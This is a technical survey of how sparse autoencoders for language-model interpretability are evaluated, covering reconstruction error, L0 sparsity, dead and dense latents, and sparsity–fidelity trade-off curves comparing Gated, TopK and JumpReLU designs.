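The formula gives about 31% unexplained variance at 16,000 latents and 22% at one million, and it levels off at 18.6%. The nonlinear part stayed at about 12.2% throughout, so the improvement came from the linear part. The researchers concluded that the nonlinear part probably contains few features that a larger SAE would learn. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and its latents were somewhat less interpretable.

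The 18.6% limit is an extrapolation. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that a constant in a fitted scaling law doesn't rule out that another method could remove the error.

Engels and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the error. First, they kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower algorithm that searches for a better combination of latents for each activation without using more of them. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part of the error, so a better choice of latents is unlikely to remove that part.

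The second remedy linearly predicted the error from the outputs of SAEs on earlier components of the model. These outputs predicted 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10% of the total error. The SAE's own output predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but the researchers warned that this figure may be misleading because the definition of that error already includes the output. These figures are all shares of variance, so they don't directly measure how much loss either remedy would recover.

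### Training on the model's output

If squared error gives the wrong weight to some directions, an obvious alternative is to train the SAE on the model's predictions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, spliced the reconstruction into a frozen language model during training and minimized

loss = KL(ŷ, y) + λ‖f‖₁

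where y is the original prediction and ŷ is the prediction with the SAE in place. The SAE can then ignore directions that don't affect the output, however much variance they carry. The cost was 2 to 3.5 times as much training time.

In a second version, the group added the squared error at all later layers to this loss. The table gives the L0 values for GPT-2 small from Braun and colleagues, with the rise in loss in nats in parentheses:

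| Layer | Trained on squared error | End-to-end | End-to-end plus later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.5 (0.016) | 33.4 (0.020) | 36.2 (0.015) |
| 6 | 69.4 (0.144) | 27.5 (0.145) | 36.8 (0.124) |
| 10 | 162.7 (0.122) | 62.3 (0.131) | 70.2 (0.144) |

At layer 6, SAEs trained end-to-end needed 60% fewer active latents than SAEs trained on squared error, for almost the same rise in loss. The second version of end-to-end training needed 47% fewer, for a slightly smaller rise. Larger dictionaries or twice as much training data didn't noticeably improve the SAEs trained on squared error, so the extra computation in end-to-end training probably doesn't explain its advantage alone.

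The main objection is that an end-to-end SAE could produce the right output through a different computation than the original model's. For instance, it might use a transformation in a later layer that the model normally uses for something else. Braun and colleagues found signs of this. Activations in later layers were much further from the originals than with an ordinary SAE, although the predictions were about equally good. Retraining with a different random seed also gave quite different latents, which suggests that many dictionaries can produce the same predictions through different computations.

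The second version largely fixed both problems. Its errors in the later layers were close to those of the ordinary SAE, and different seeds gave similar latents. This makes it the more convincing of the two, though its check on the later layers uses squared error, which can miss small deviations in sensitive directions.

Braun and colleagues also considered the worry that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They replied that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of the model's performance, so it makes sense to optimize for this directly. That is a reasonable defense of the training method, but a low delta loss is weaker evidence that an SAE's latents are the model's features when the SAE was trained to match the model's output.

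Later tests support this caution. Lee and Heimersheim shifted GPT-2's activations along the directions of individual latents and found that latents from end-to-end training affected the predictions no more than ordinary ones did. At an L0 of about 30, the latents trained only on KL divergence had the least effect. The researchers suggest that these latents' directions may be spread more evenly through activation space, including parts to which the model is less sensitive.

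Much of the improvement in loss may not require new latents. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) used a combined KL divergence and squared error loss for only the last 25 million training tokens. This cut the rise in loss by 20 to 50%, about as much as full end-to-end training did. Small trainable additions called adapters, including simple linear ones, gave similar improvements, and the gains were not additive when the methods were combined. The paper infers that the methods all correct the same simple error. On SAEBench's tests of usefulness, some scores rose and others fell.

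*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes another approach, which is to preserve the information that a linear readout can extract from the activation. Its guarantees apply to new readouts fitted to the reconstructions. The paper notes that they don't ensure the original model's fixed weights can use this information.

### What a small loss gap can hide

Loss recovered is averaged over ordinary text, so damage to rare behavior barely changes it. Suppose a model needs some ability on one token in 10,000, and an SAE destroys that ability, raising the loss on those tokens by 5 nats. This adds only 0.0005 nats to the delta loss. If the gap between the intact and ablated losses is 7.5 nats, loss recovered falls by less than 0.01 percentage points. An SAE could therefore have an excellent score and still omit what a researcher is looking for, such as signs of deception.

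SAEs also seem especially likely to omit rare features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on synthetic data in which some features were much more common than others. All four explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Larger dictionaries may help with rare features, but Engels and colleagues found that the tokens large SAEs reconstruct poorly are mostly the same ones that small SAEs do.

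The error can also contain something a particular task depends on. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* examined how Gemma 2 2B makes a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause, as in "the keys that the man holds are". The circuit included both latents and the SAEs' errors, and removing the errors destroyed performance. Restoring a small group of latents in later layers repaired it. The researchers suggest that the errors may contain intermediate steps that the model represents across several layers, but they couldn't complete their planned test of this.

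One reader of Gurnee's post argued that if the SAE lowers the probability of the correct token, it has probably lost behavior worth explaining, while changes among other tokens may just be noise. But the reader acknowledged that a model's confident mistakes might deserve explanation too.

To check whether an SAE damages a specific behavior, researchers can splice it into the model, run text that exercises that behavior, and report the result separately from the general average. If they don't know in advance which behavior is at risk, the tail of the per-token KL divergence is more informative than its mean. Gurnee reported the 99.9th percentile for this purpose, though on 2 million tokens that doesn't show how large the divergence gets on the worst 2,000.

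## Measuring L0

For a single activation x, the symbol ‖f(x)‖₀ stands for the number of active latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues define L0 as the expected value of this count:

L0 = E[‖f(x)‖₀]

Researchers estimate it by counting the active latents at each token of an evaluation text and taking the average. They can also calculate it one latent at a time. If pᵢ is the firing rate of latent i, meaning the share of tokens on which it is active, then an SAE with W latents has

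L0 = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_W

L0 equals the sum of the latents' firing rates. We can see this in a table with a row for each token and a column for each latent, with a 1 wherever the latent fires and a 0 elsewhere. L0 is the average row total, and the sum of the firing rates is the sum of the column averages. Both equal the number of ones divided by the number of tokens.

Thirty latents that each fire on half of all tokens contribute 30 × 0.5 = 15 to L0. If the SAE has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 60, these 30 make up less than 0.2% of its latents but account for a quarter of its L0. The other 16,354 contribute the remaining 45, so each fires on an average of about 0.28% of tokens.

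### Training towards a chosen L0

Gradient descent can't minimize L0 directly, because a count has no useful slope. If a latent's value falls from 0.30 to 0.29, the latent still adds one to L0, but the L1 penalty falls by 0.01λ. Training with the L1 penalty therefore steadily pushes the latent's value towards zero.

L1 is a reasonable substitute for L0 because it is usually lower when fewer latents produce the same vector. One latent with a value of 2 and four perpendicular latents with values of 1 both produce a vector of length 2, but their L1 sums are 2 and 4. However, L1 also increases with the size of the values, so penalizing it causes shrinkage. A single latent with a value of 10 has an L1 of 10, higher than the four latents' sum of 4, although its L0 is 1 and theirs is 4.

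According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the Gemma Scope SAEs, which are JumpReLU autoencoders, learned their thresholds from a penalty on L0. Training used straight-through estimators, which compute the real L0 but substitute an artificial slope when updating the thresholds. This can work because the average L0 over many tokens changes gradually as a threshold rises, even though the L0 for each token jumps.

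The easiest way to set L0 is to fix k in a TopK autoencoder. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a drawback: every token must then use exactly k latents, whether its activation is simple or complicated. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of latents per token, so individual tokens can use more or fewer.

To reach a target L0 with a sparsity penalty, researchers have to pick a coefficient, train the SAE, measure its L0 and try again. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) aimed for L0 values of 16 and 32 on Pythia-70M and got 18.2 and 33.9. Gao and colleagues wanted to compare several designs at an L0 of 128 and had to interpolate between SAEs with L0 values above and below it.

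A controller can adjust the coefficient during training instead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark that uses artificial activations with known features, keep a running average of L0 and compare it with the target after every batch. If the average is too high, the controller multiplies the coefficient by 1 + Δ, and if it is too low, by 1 − Δ, where

Δ = 0.0003 × g × tanh(10 × |average − target| / target)

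The tanh function levels off at 1, so the coefficient never changes by more than 0.03% per batch. The factor g is normally 1, but drops to 0.01 when L0 is already moving towards the target, to avoid overshooting. With a target of 25 and a running average of 30, the coefficient rises by 0.029%, or by 0.00029% if L0 is already falling. At the maximum rate, the coefficient would double in about 2,300 batches, and a training run has about 195,000.

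### Variation between tokens and weak activations

An SAE that uses 10 latents on half of all tokens and 90 on the other half has an L0 of 50, and so does a TopK autoencoder with k = 50. But someone trying to explain a particular prediction would have either 10 or 90 active latents to consider at each token with the first, and 50 with the second.

Firing rates don't show how much the number of active latents varies between tokens, because their sum is the same whether or not the latents fire together. Suppose 100 latents each fire on half of all tokens. If they fire independently, nearly every token has between 35 and 65 active latents, but if they all fire together, every token has either 0 or 100. Reporting a few percentiles of the count alongside the average would show the difference. Chaudhry and colleagues record the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for their metrics.

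L0 also does not measure how strongly a latent fires. An activation of 0.01 counts as much as one of 10, so an SAE with many faint activations can have a high L0 even if a few latents account for almost all of the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU autoencoder with a weak penalty and then removing its smallest activations sometimes worked better than reaching the same L0 with a stronger penalty. L0 therefore depends on both the SAE and the rule that determines which latents stay on during evaluation.

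Weak activations also seem harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues automatically described each latent with short token patterns. At a similar L0 and the same width, the patterns matched a share of activations more than 1.5 times as large for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly more false alarms. The researchers took this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations.

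### Dead latents

A latent that never fires adds nothing to L0, so an SAE with 90% dead latents can have the same L0 as one with none. The first SAE's working dictionary is much smaller than its published width. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier autoencoder with 34 million latents, only 12 million of which were alive.

Latents can die because ReLU passes back no gradient when its input is negative. If a latent's input is negative on every token, it gets no training signal that could revive it. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. Only 7% were dead in their autoencoder with 16 million latents, because they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

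The reported share of dead latents also depends on how much data researchers check. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso evaluate on 1 million samples. A latent that fires independently at random, once per 10 million tokens on average, has a 37% chance of not firing in 10 million tokens and a 90% chance of not firing in 1 million. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many of the apparently dead latents in their sparsest SAEs did fire occasionally.

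### How TopK concentrates activity

Chaudhry and colleagues argue that TopK reconstructs activations well by relying on a small part of its dictionary. They compared it with their own method, which adds a squared penalty to L1 and adjusts the L1 penalty for each latent. Both SAEs had 4,096 latents and reconstructed the layer 3 residual stream of Pythia-70M.

At an L0 near 32, 13.9% of the TopK latents were dead, compared with 1.3% for the new method, but TopK explained more variance (76% against 72%). The researchers interpret the cosine similarity of 0.99 between the two most similar TopK latents as redundancy. But the most similar pair in their own method had a similarity of 0.96, and one pair out of more than 8 million is little evidence of how similar the others are.

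The evidence at an L0 near 128 is stronger. The most active 10% of the TopK latents accounted for 86.1% of all firings, compared with 48.2% for the new method. L0 is the sum of the latents' firing rates, so about 110 of the 128 TopK latents active on a typical token came from the same 410, which fired on 27% of tokens on average. The other 3,686 averaged about 0.5%. TopK also had more dead latents (12.0% against 3.1%) but again explained more variance (90% against 85%).

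The group trained these TopK autoencoders without the auxiliary loss normally used to reduce dead latents. The omission matters most in their experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, where 88% of the 131,072 TopK latents were dead at an L0 of 32 and 80% were dead at 128. An L0 of 128 is also high for Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions. Gao and colleagues found that latents become dense and several measures of their quality worsen as k approaches the number of dimensions.

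The paper's explanation for the improvement is also doubtful. It attributes the more even activity to a heavier penalty on very active latents, but its formula gives those latents a lighter L1 penalty. The squared penalty seems a more likely cause, because it tends to spread activity across correlated latents.

### Are dense latents defects?

Concentrated activity is a problem only if the latents that fire most often don't represent anything the language model uses. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) investigates this mainly with Gemma Scope SAEs, counting a latent as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens.

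They first tested whether training creates dense latents. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. Training for longer didn't reduce the number of dense latents. These results are good evidence that the density comes from the activations, though they don't show that each dense latent matches one feature.

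Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent can't take negative values, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If exactly one of the pair is active on every token, the pair adds 1 to L0. The 30 latents that fire half the time in the earlier example could therefore be 15 such pairs, each representing a quantity that is always present.

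Sun and colleagues also identified what some dense latents do:

- Some track the position of a token within its sentence, paragraph or context. A model needs this information all the time, so it makes sense for these latents to be dense.
- At layer 25, about 20% of the dense latents raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter.
- About 40% of the dense latents at that layer lie largely in directions that have little direct effect on which token comes next. Some of these affect how confident the prediction is.
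- Others seem to change meaning with the text. One pair in layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

Sun and colleagues tested the last group by pushing the model's activations towards one latent of a pair and asking a second language model which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the second model judged 2 to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same document, but 53 to 80% when they came from other documents. If this interpretation is right, these latents are useful to the model but have no fixed meaning for a researcher to label. The researchers couldn't rule out that the latents represent general properties that are hard to describe.

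They explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. A high firing rate is therefore a reason to inspect a latent, but not a sufficient reason to discard it. Penalizing dense latents to lower L0 could remove information that the model uses on most tokens.

### Comparing L0 across widths, layers and models

Researchers can compare L0 values directly only when the SAEs have the same width, are applied to the same site in the same language model, and are evaluated on the same text with the same counting rule.

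Wider dictionaries have more directions to choose from, so they can reconstruct an activation equally well with fewer active latents. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the normalized squared error of their GPT-4 autoencoders as a function of width and the number of active latents, k. With 32 active latents, the formula gives an error of about 0.42 at a width of 131,072 and 0.30 at 16.8 million. To reach 0.30, the narrower autoencoder would need about 270 active latents.

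A narrow SAE may also need a lower L0 because it can't represent every feature. In a toy model from *Sparse but Wrong*, each input contained an average of 11 features, of which 7.6 were among the first 25. SAEs with 25 latents learned the cleanest directions when their L0 was near 7.6.

Dense latents contribute more to L0 in some layers than in others. Sun and colleagues found that the share of dense latents in Gemma 2 2B was stable through the middle layers and rose in the last two. An SAE near the output may therefore have fewer active latents left for rarer concepts than a middle-layer SAE with the same L0.

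Larger language models are harder to reconstruct at a given L0. With k fixed at 32, Gao and colleagues needed wider autoencoders to reach the same error on larger models. Dividing L0 by the number of dimensions doesn't correct for this, since the number of features present may not grow in proportion. But the ratio helps identify SAEs that are barely sparse. An L0 of 128 is a quarter of the number of dimensions in Pythia-70M and only 1/32 of the number in Llama 3.1 8B.

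### Why a low L0 doesn't guarantee a short explanation

An explanation that uses few latents may still be long if each latent takes a lot of information to specify. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) measures this by treating the SAE as a way of sending activations to someone else:

description length = bits for the latent values + bits for the decoder

The paper proposes choosing the SAE with the shortest description among those whose reconstruction error is below a set limit. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) also treats the latents as a message, but its sender transmits only the latents.

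Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which L0 is useless as a measure of description length. An autoencoder with unlimited latents could assign one to every possible activation and reconstruct each perfectly with a single active latent, so L0 would be 1. If activations had 100 coordinates with 10 possible values each, the dictionary would need 10¹⁰⁰ latents. Naming the active one would take about 332 bits, the same as sending the coordinates themselves, so the SAE would not compress the activations at all.

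Two sets of latents can add the same amount to L0 but take different numbers of bits to record, depending on how often each latent fires. If each latent has its own code, recording whether a latent with firing rate p is on takes at least −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per token on average. Thirty latents that each fire on half of tokens add 15 to L0 and need 30 bits per token, while 15,000 latents that each fire on 0.1% of tokens also add 15 but need about 171 bits.

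By this standard, the concentration that Chaudhry and colleagues criticize has an advantage. Their entropy figures at an L0 near 128 imply that naming one active latent takes about 9.1 bits with TopK and 10.8 bits with their method. But a shorter message isn't necessarily easier to interpret, particularly if a few latents fire all the time and have no clear meaning.

In more realistic cases, a lower L0 often shortens the message but requires a larger decoder. In the GPT-4 example, naming 32 latents out of 16.8 million takes at most 32 × 24 = 768 bits, while naming 270 out of 131,072 takes up to 270 × 17 = 4,590 bits. But the wider autoencoder has 128 times as many decoder directions to send and latents for a person to interpret.

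L0 also covers only one token at one site, whereas a prediction depends on many tokens and layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used SAEs at all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, with 425,984 latents in total, to find which latents explained the model's response to a change in its prompt. Only latents whose values differed between the original and changed prompts could receive a nonzero score, which still left 10,700 to 31,100 latents per example.

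## Drawing and reading the trade-off curve

Almost any training method can raise loss recovered by letting more latents fire, so the loss recovered and L0 of a single SAE are weak evidence about the method used to train it. Researchers instead train several SAEs at different sparsity levels and plot the loss recovered of each against its L0.

### Running a sweep

1. Fix the language model, the site, the training text, the dictionary width and the training budget.
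2. Train SAEs at several sparsity levels by changing only the penalty coefficient, k or the target L0. Levels such as 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 work better than evenly spaced ones, because fidelity changes fastest when L0 is low.
3. Measure the L0 and fidelity of every SAE on the same held-out text.
4. Plot each SAE as a point, with L0 on the horizontal axis and loss recovered, delta loss or variance explained on the vertical axis.
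5. Do the same for the other method, with its own search for a good learning rate, and compare the two curves.

The vertical gap between the curves is the difference in fidelity at equal L0, and the horizontal gap is the difference in L0 at equal fidelity.

### When one SAE beats another

In an invented example, SAE A has an L0 of 40 and recovers 96% of the loss, B has an L0 of 60 and recovers 95%, and C has an L0 of 90 and recovers 98%. A dominates B because it uses fewer latents and recovers more of the loss. Neither A nor C dominates the other, so someone might choose A for shorter explanations or C for a more accurate substitute for the activation.

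The Pareto frontier consists of the SAEs that no other SAE dominates, here A and C. A training method is a Pareto improvement over another if its frontier has higher fidelity at every L0.

Dominance compares SAEs only on the two plotted quantities. On synthetic data, a trained SAE can beat the true dictionary on both. In an example from the post *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, an SAE does so with latents that are almost unrelated to the true features. *Sparse but Wrong* also objects that such plots imply any sufficiently low L0 is equally valid.

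### How L1 lowers the curve

Gated SAEs are a good case to study because Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the scores of individual training runs. Their method addresses shrinkage, the tendency of the L1 penalty to make latent values too small.

Suppose an SAE has a single latent, which points exactly along an activation of length 1. If the latent's value is f, the training loss is

(1 − f)² + λf

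which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the SAE therefore rebuilds 1/2 instead of 1. L0 would be 1 either way, so shrinkage lowers the SAE's point on the plot without moving it to the left.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure shrinkage with

γ = (mean of ‖x̂‖²) / (mean of x̂ · x)

Dividing every reconstruction by γ gives the lowest squared error that rescaling alone can achieve. In the one-latent example, γ is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. For ordinary L1-trained SAEs on the layer 20 residual stream of Gemma-7B, γ was 0.77 at an L0 of 10.4 and 0.88 at an L0 of 27.8. For the Gated SAEs at this site, γ was always between 0.99 and 1.04.

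### How gating works

Each latent in a Gated SAE has a gate, which turns it on or off, and a separate estimate of its size:

gate = 1 if w · (x − b) + c₁ > 0, and 0 otherwise

size = ReLU(eʳ w · (x − b) + c₂)

latent value = gate × size

Both paths use the same direction w, so each latent needs only two more parameters than before, the scale r and a second offset.

The gate is a step function and passes back no gradient, so training applies the L1 penalty to the positive part of the value that the gate compares with zero. Another loss term penalizes the error when a frozen copy of the decoder reconstructs the activation from these positive values alone, which trains the gates to detect something useful. The copy is frozen so that these values, which the L1 penalty shrinks, can't distort the dictionary. When the researchers let this term update the decoder too, performance fell.

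A Gated SAE with shared directions is equivalent to a JumpReLU autoencoder, whose threshold can reduce false activations without shrinking the values of true ones. As a toy example, suppose the activation's projection onto a latent's direction is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 when a feature is absent, and around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is present. A ReLU latent that starts firing at 0 fires in half of the cases where the feature is absent. Starting at 1 reduces this to 16%, but the latent's value is then the projection minus 1, so projections of 2 and 3 become 1 and 2, and no single rescaling can restore both. A JumpReLU latent can start firing at 1 and still return 2 and 3.

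### Half as many latents for the same loss

In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the peer-reviewed version of their 2024 paper, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with ordinary ones on Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B and a one-layer model. The extra loss term makes each training step of a Gated SAE use 50% more compute. To match this, they gave the ordinary SAEs 50% wider dictionaries, with 196,608 latents against 131,072 on Gemma-7B.

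The table shows some of their runs on the layer 20 residual stream of Gemma-7B, with delta loss in nats:

| SAE | L0 | Loss recovered | Delta loss | Latents alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | 12.3 | 97.14% | 0.49 | 97% |
| Ordinary | 13.8 | 93.68% | 1.08 | 97% |
| Ordinary | 27.8 | 97.15% | 0.49 | 88% |
| Gated | 28.0 | 98.53% | 0.25 | 99% |
| Ordinary | 46.4 | 97.95% | 0.35 | 100% |
| Gated | 67.3 | 99.30% | 0.12 | 99% |
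| Ordinary | 124.8 | 97.69% | 0.39 | 12% |

At about 97.1% loss recovered, the Gated SAE used 12.3 active latents and the ordinary one used 27.8. At an L0 of about 28, the Gated SAE had roughly half the delta loss. The researchers report that, at many sites, Gated SAEs reached the same loss recovered with half the L0, and their human raters found the latents of both designs similarly interpretable. But both SAEs at 97.1% are rather damaging, since they raise loss by 0.49 nats, which increases perplexity by 63%.

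The ordinary SAE in the last row has more active latents than the one at 46.4 but a worse reconstruction. The researchers attribute such reversals to training difficulties. Dead latents seem closely involved. Of the 11 ordinary SAEs at this site, the six on the frontier had at least 88% of their latents alive, and the five that others dominated had at most 36% alive.

At layer 27, no ordinary residual stream SAE had more than about 3% of its latents alive. One with an L0 of 63.4 recovered 62% of the loss, while a Gated SAE with an L0 of 54.4 recovered 90%. The ordinary SAE had about 6,000 live latents and the Gated SAE about 44,000. This comparison is much less fair than the one at layer 20, because the gap reflects the number of live latents as well as how effectively each design uses them.

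The paper claims a Pareto improvement at every site, although an appendix to the earlier version makes an exception for one site in Gemma-7B. That site may be the layer 27 MLP, where an ordinary SAE with an L0 of 20.5 recovered 95.1% of the loss and a Gated SAE with an L0 of 20.3 recovered 94.1%.

The researchers also allow that removing the many faint activations of ordinary SAEs after training might close part of the gap.

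### Where the improvement comes from

Reduced shrinkage explains only a small part of Gated SAEs' gain over ordinary SAEs. On the one-layer model, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze an ordinary SAE's directions and trained only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap to the Gated SAEs remained. They concluded that Gated training also finds better encoder and decoder directions.

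Another experiment suggests that the encoder matters more than the dictionary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced each SAE's encoder with gradient pursuit, the slower search for a good combination of latents. Gradient pursuit can use any number of latents, so they could draw a whole trade-off curve from a single dictionary. With this search, the best Gated dictionary was only marginally better than the best ordinary one. However, the best Gated dictionary came from a much sparser SAE than the best ordinary one, whose SAE had an L0 near 100.

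### TopK and JumpReLU on the same plot

Gao and colleagues used the same kind of plot to argue for TopK. With 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower squared error at a given L0 than ReLU and ProLU (a related activation function with a threshold), and was comparable to Gated. With 131,072 latents, TopK did better than the other activation functions on the language model's loss. They found that TopK's advantage over earlier methods was larger on the model's loss than on squared error, so the ranking of two methods can depend on which measure of fidelity is plotted.

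Its advantage over ReLU also grew with dictionary width, so comparing small dictionaries can underestimate the gap between two methods at a larger scale.

JumpReLU's advantage over these newer designs is smaller. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) cite earlier comparisons and call JumpReLU a slight Pareto improvement over other approaches. They also value it because its training method can penalize latents that fire too often, a benefit the trade-off curve doesn't measure.

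### How the curve moves with width

A trade-off curve belongs to one dictionary width. For the GPT-4 autoencoders of Gao and colleagues, with width n and k active latents, the fitted formula for normalized squared error is:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term falls as the dictionary gets wider. The second doesn't depend on width, so it is the error that would remain with an unlimited number of latents. The formula gives these errors:

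| Width | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Making the narrowest dictionary eight times wider reduces the error almost as much as quadrupling the number of active latents. Someone who plots a new method at one million latents against an old one at 131,072 could mistake the effect of width for an improvement in the method.

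The negative coefficient on ln k ln n means width helps more when more latents are active. Doubling the width reduces the first term by 11% at k = 32 and by 14% at k = 128.

The group had not expected an error that width can't remove, but adding a term for it made the formula fit much better. They suggest that activations may contain some unstructured noise, which is very hard for an SAE to model. The formula holds only for small k, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions.

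Gao and colleagues also question whether squared errors at different widths are comparable, since a wider dictionary makes a low error easier to achieve. They consider this less of a problem for language models, which are used for their predictions. An SAE is used for its latents, so a lower error is useful only if it comes with better latents.

### Replacing the curve with one number

Curves are hard to read when five or six methods lie close together. The forum post *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance* proposes plotting the share of loss not recovered against 1/L0. If the points lie on a straight line through the origin, its slope summarizes the whole curve. Using residual stream results taken from other work, the post finds that Gated SAEs outperform ordinary ones by a factor of about 2.7.

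A straight line can't be right for very sparse SAEs, because y would keep rising past 1. The post therefore prefers a Hill curve, a formula from biology that levels off:

y = sʰ / (sʰ + aʰ)

Here a is the value of s at which the SAE loses half of the recoverable loss, and h controls the shape. With h fixed at 1, a is the only number to fit. The post needed to vary h as well for MLP and attention SAEs, and reports these values:

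| Site | Ordinary a | Ordinary h | Gated a | Gated h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 1.04 | 1.01 | 6.28 | 0.816 |
| MLP | 1.16 | 0.461 | 7.29 | 0.383 |
| Attention | 0.256 | 0.826 | 1.28 | 0.6 |

In the residual stream, a is six times as large for Gated SAEs, which means they need one-sixth the L0 to recover half of the loss. The L0 values at that point are 0.96 and 0.16, far below anything researchers would use. At 97% loss recovered, the same fitted curves give L0 values of 30 and 11, a ratio of 2.7. At 99% they give 91 and 44, a ratio of about 2. The ratio changes because the two methods have different values of h, so no single number describes the gap between them.

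It is also unclear whether the formula has the right shape. According to the post, a power law or a straight line with an intercept fits some of the MLP and attention results about as well. Its results for transcoders (networks that predict a later activation from an earlier one) sometimes curved the other way. The leveling off at y = 1 assumes mean ablation, because an SAE with no active latents can still beat zero ablation through its decoder offset.

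Two points are enough to determine a and h exactly, so a frontier of four SAEs leaves only two to test the fit. A fitted number might help sort many similar runs, but the ratio of L0 values at a stated fidelity is easier to check. Commenters on the post recommended using logarithmic axes and plotting delta loss instead of loss recovered.

### Current practice

The large public collections have few points per curve. Gemma Scope 2, which Google released in December 2025, covers five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For every layer, McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents at target L0 values of 10 and 100. For four layers of each model, they added more widths and used targets of 10, 50 and 150, which still gives only three points per curve at fixed width.

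A penalty proportional to the squared distance between L0 and its target pushes L0 up when it is too low and down when it is too high. SAEs trained with the same target should therefore end up at similar L0 values, where readers can compare their fidelity directly.

Other parts of the training make Gemma Scope 2 harder to compare with earlier collections. A second penalty discourages latents that fire very often. Gemma Scope 2 also uses a version of Matryoshka training, which *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends for reducing absorption. An SAE trained for such goals may fall below the trade-off curve of SAEs trained only for fidelity and sparsity, and still be more useful. A few SAEs also had a short final phase of training on the language model's predictions, so they shouldn't be plotted on the same curve as SAEs without that phase.

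*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes JumpReLU autoencoders trained for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. Those for Qwen3-1.7B cover three sites in every layer, with two dictionary sizes (about 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and two target L0 values (80 and 160). With two L0 targets, each curve has only two points, which can show whether fidelity rises with L0 but not how the curve bends.

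On average across layers, the higher L0 barely changed the variance explained but generally improved delta loss. A plot of variance explained alone would make the extra 80 latents look almost worthless.

The averages also hide large differences between layers. In the residual stream and MLP, SAEs preserved the model's performance well in the first two layers, much worse in layers 2 to 4 (counting from zero), and gradually better after that. Attention SAEs did worst overall. Lieberum and colleagues had found the highest delta loss in the residual stream of Gemma 2, so the ranking of sites differs between the two collections. One possible reason is that Gemma Scope's SAEs reconstruct attention outputs before the layer's final linear transformation, while those of He and colleagues reconstruct them after it.

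Wider attention SAEs were also less stable than narrower ones at the same L0. He and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary splits features into less consistent pieces. Another possible explanation is that they used the same learning rate for both widths. Gao and colleagues found that the highest learning rate at which training converges falls with the square root of the width, so making a dictionary four times as wide halves that maximum.

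Some sites have no meaningful curve. On the layer 27 attention output of Gemma-7B, two of Rajamanoharan and colleagues' ordinary SAEs had an L0 of 0.0 and recovered 121% of the loss. They found that replacing this activation with its mean improved the model's predictions on their text, so an SAE could score above 100% without any active latents.

### Common errors in comparing curves

Autoencoders of the same width can need different amounts of training compute. If Rajamanoharan and colleagues had used the same width for both designs, their Gated SAEs would have had 50% more training compute and a larger lead. Gao and colleagues' formula suggests that, for a TopK autoencoder with 131,072 latents and k = 32, making the dictionary 50% wider reduces the error about as much as raising k to 39.

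Comparing SAEs trained on the same amount of data can also be unfair. On GPT-4 activations, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as the width to the power 0.65, so an SAE eight times as wide needs almost four times as many. Training every width on the same number of tokens therefore leaves the widest SAEs undertrained and makes width look less useful than it is. Restarting dead latents during training causes a similar problem. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that each restart raised both L0 and loss recovered, so these values may not have settled if training stops soon after a restart.

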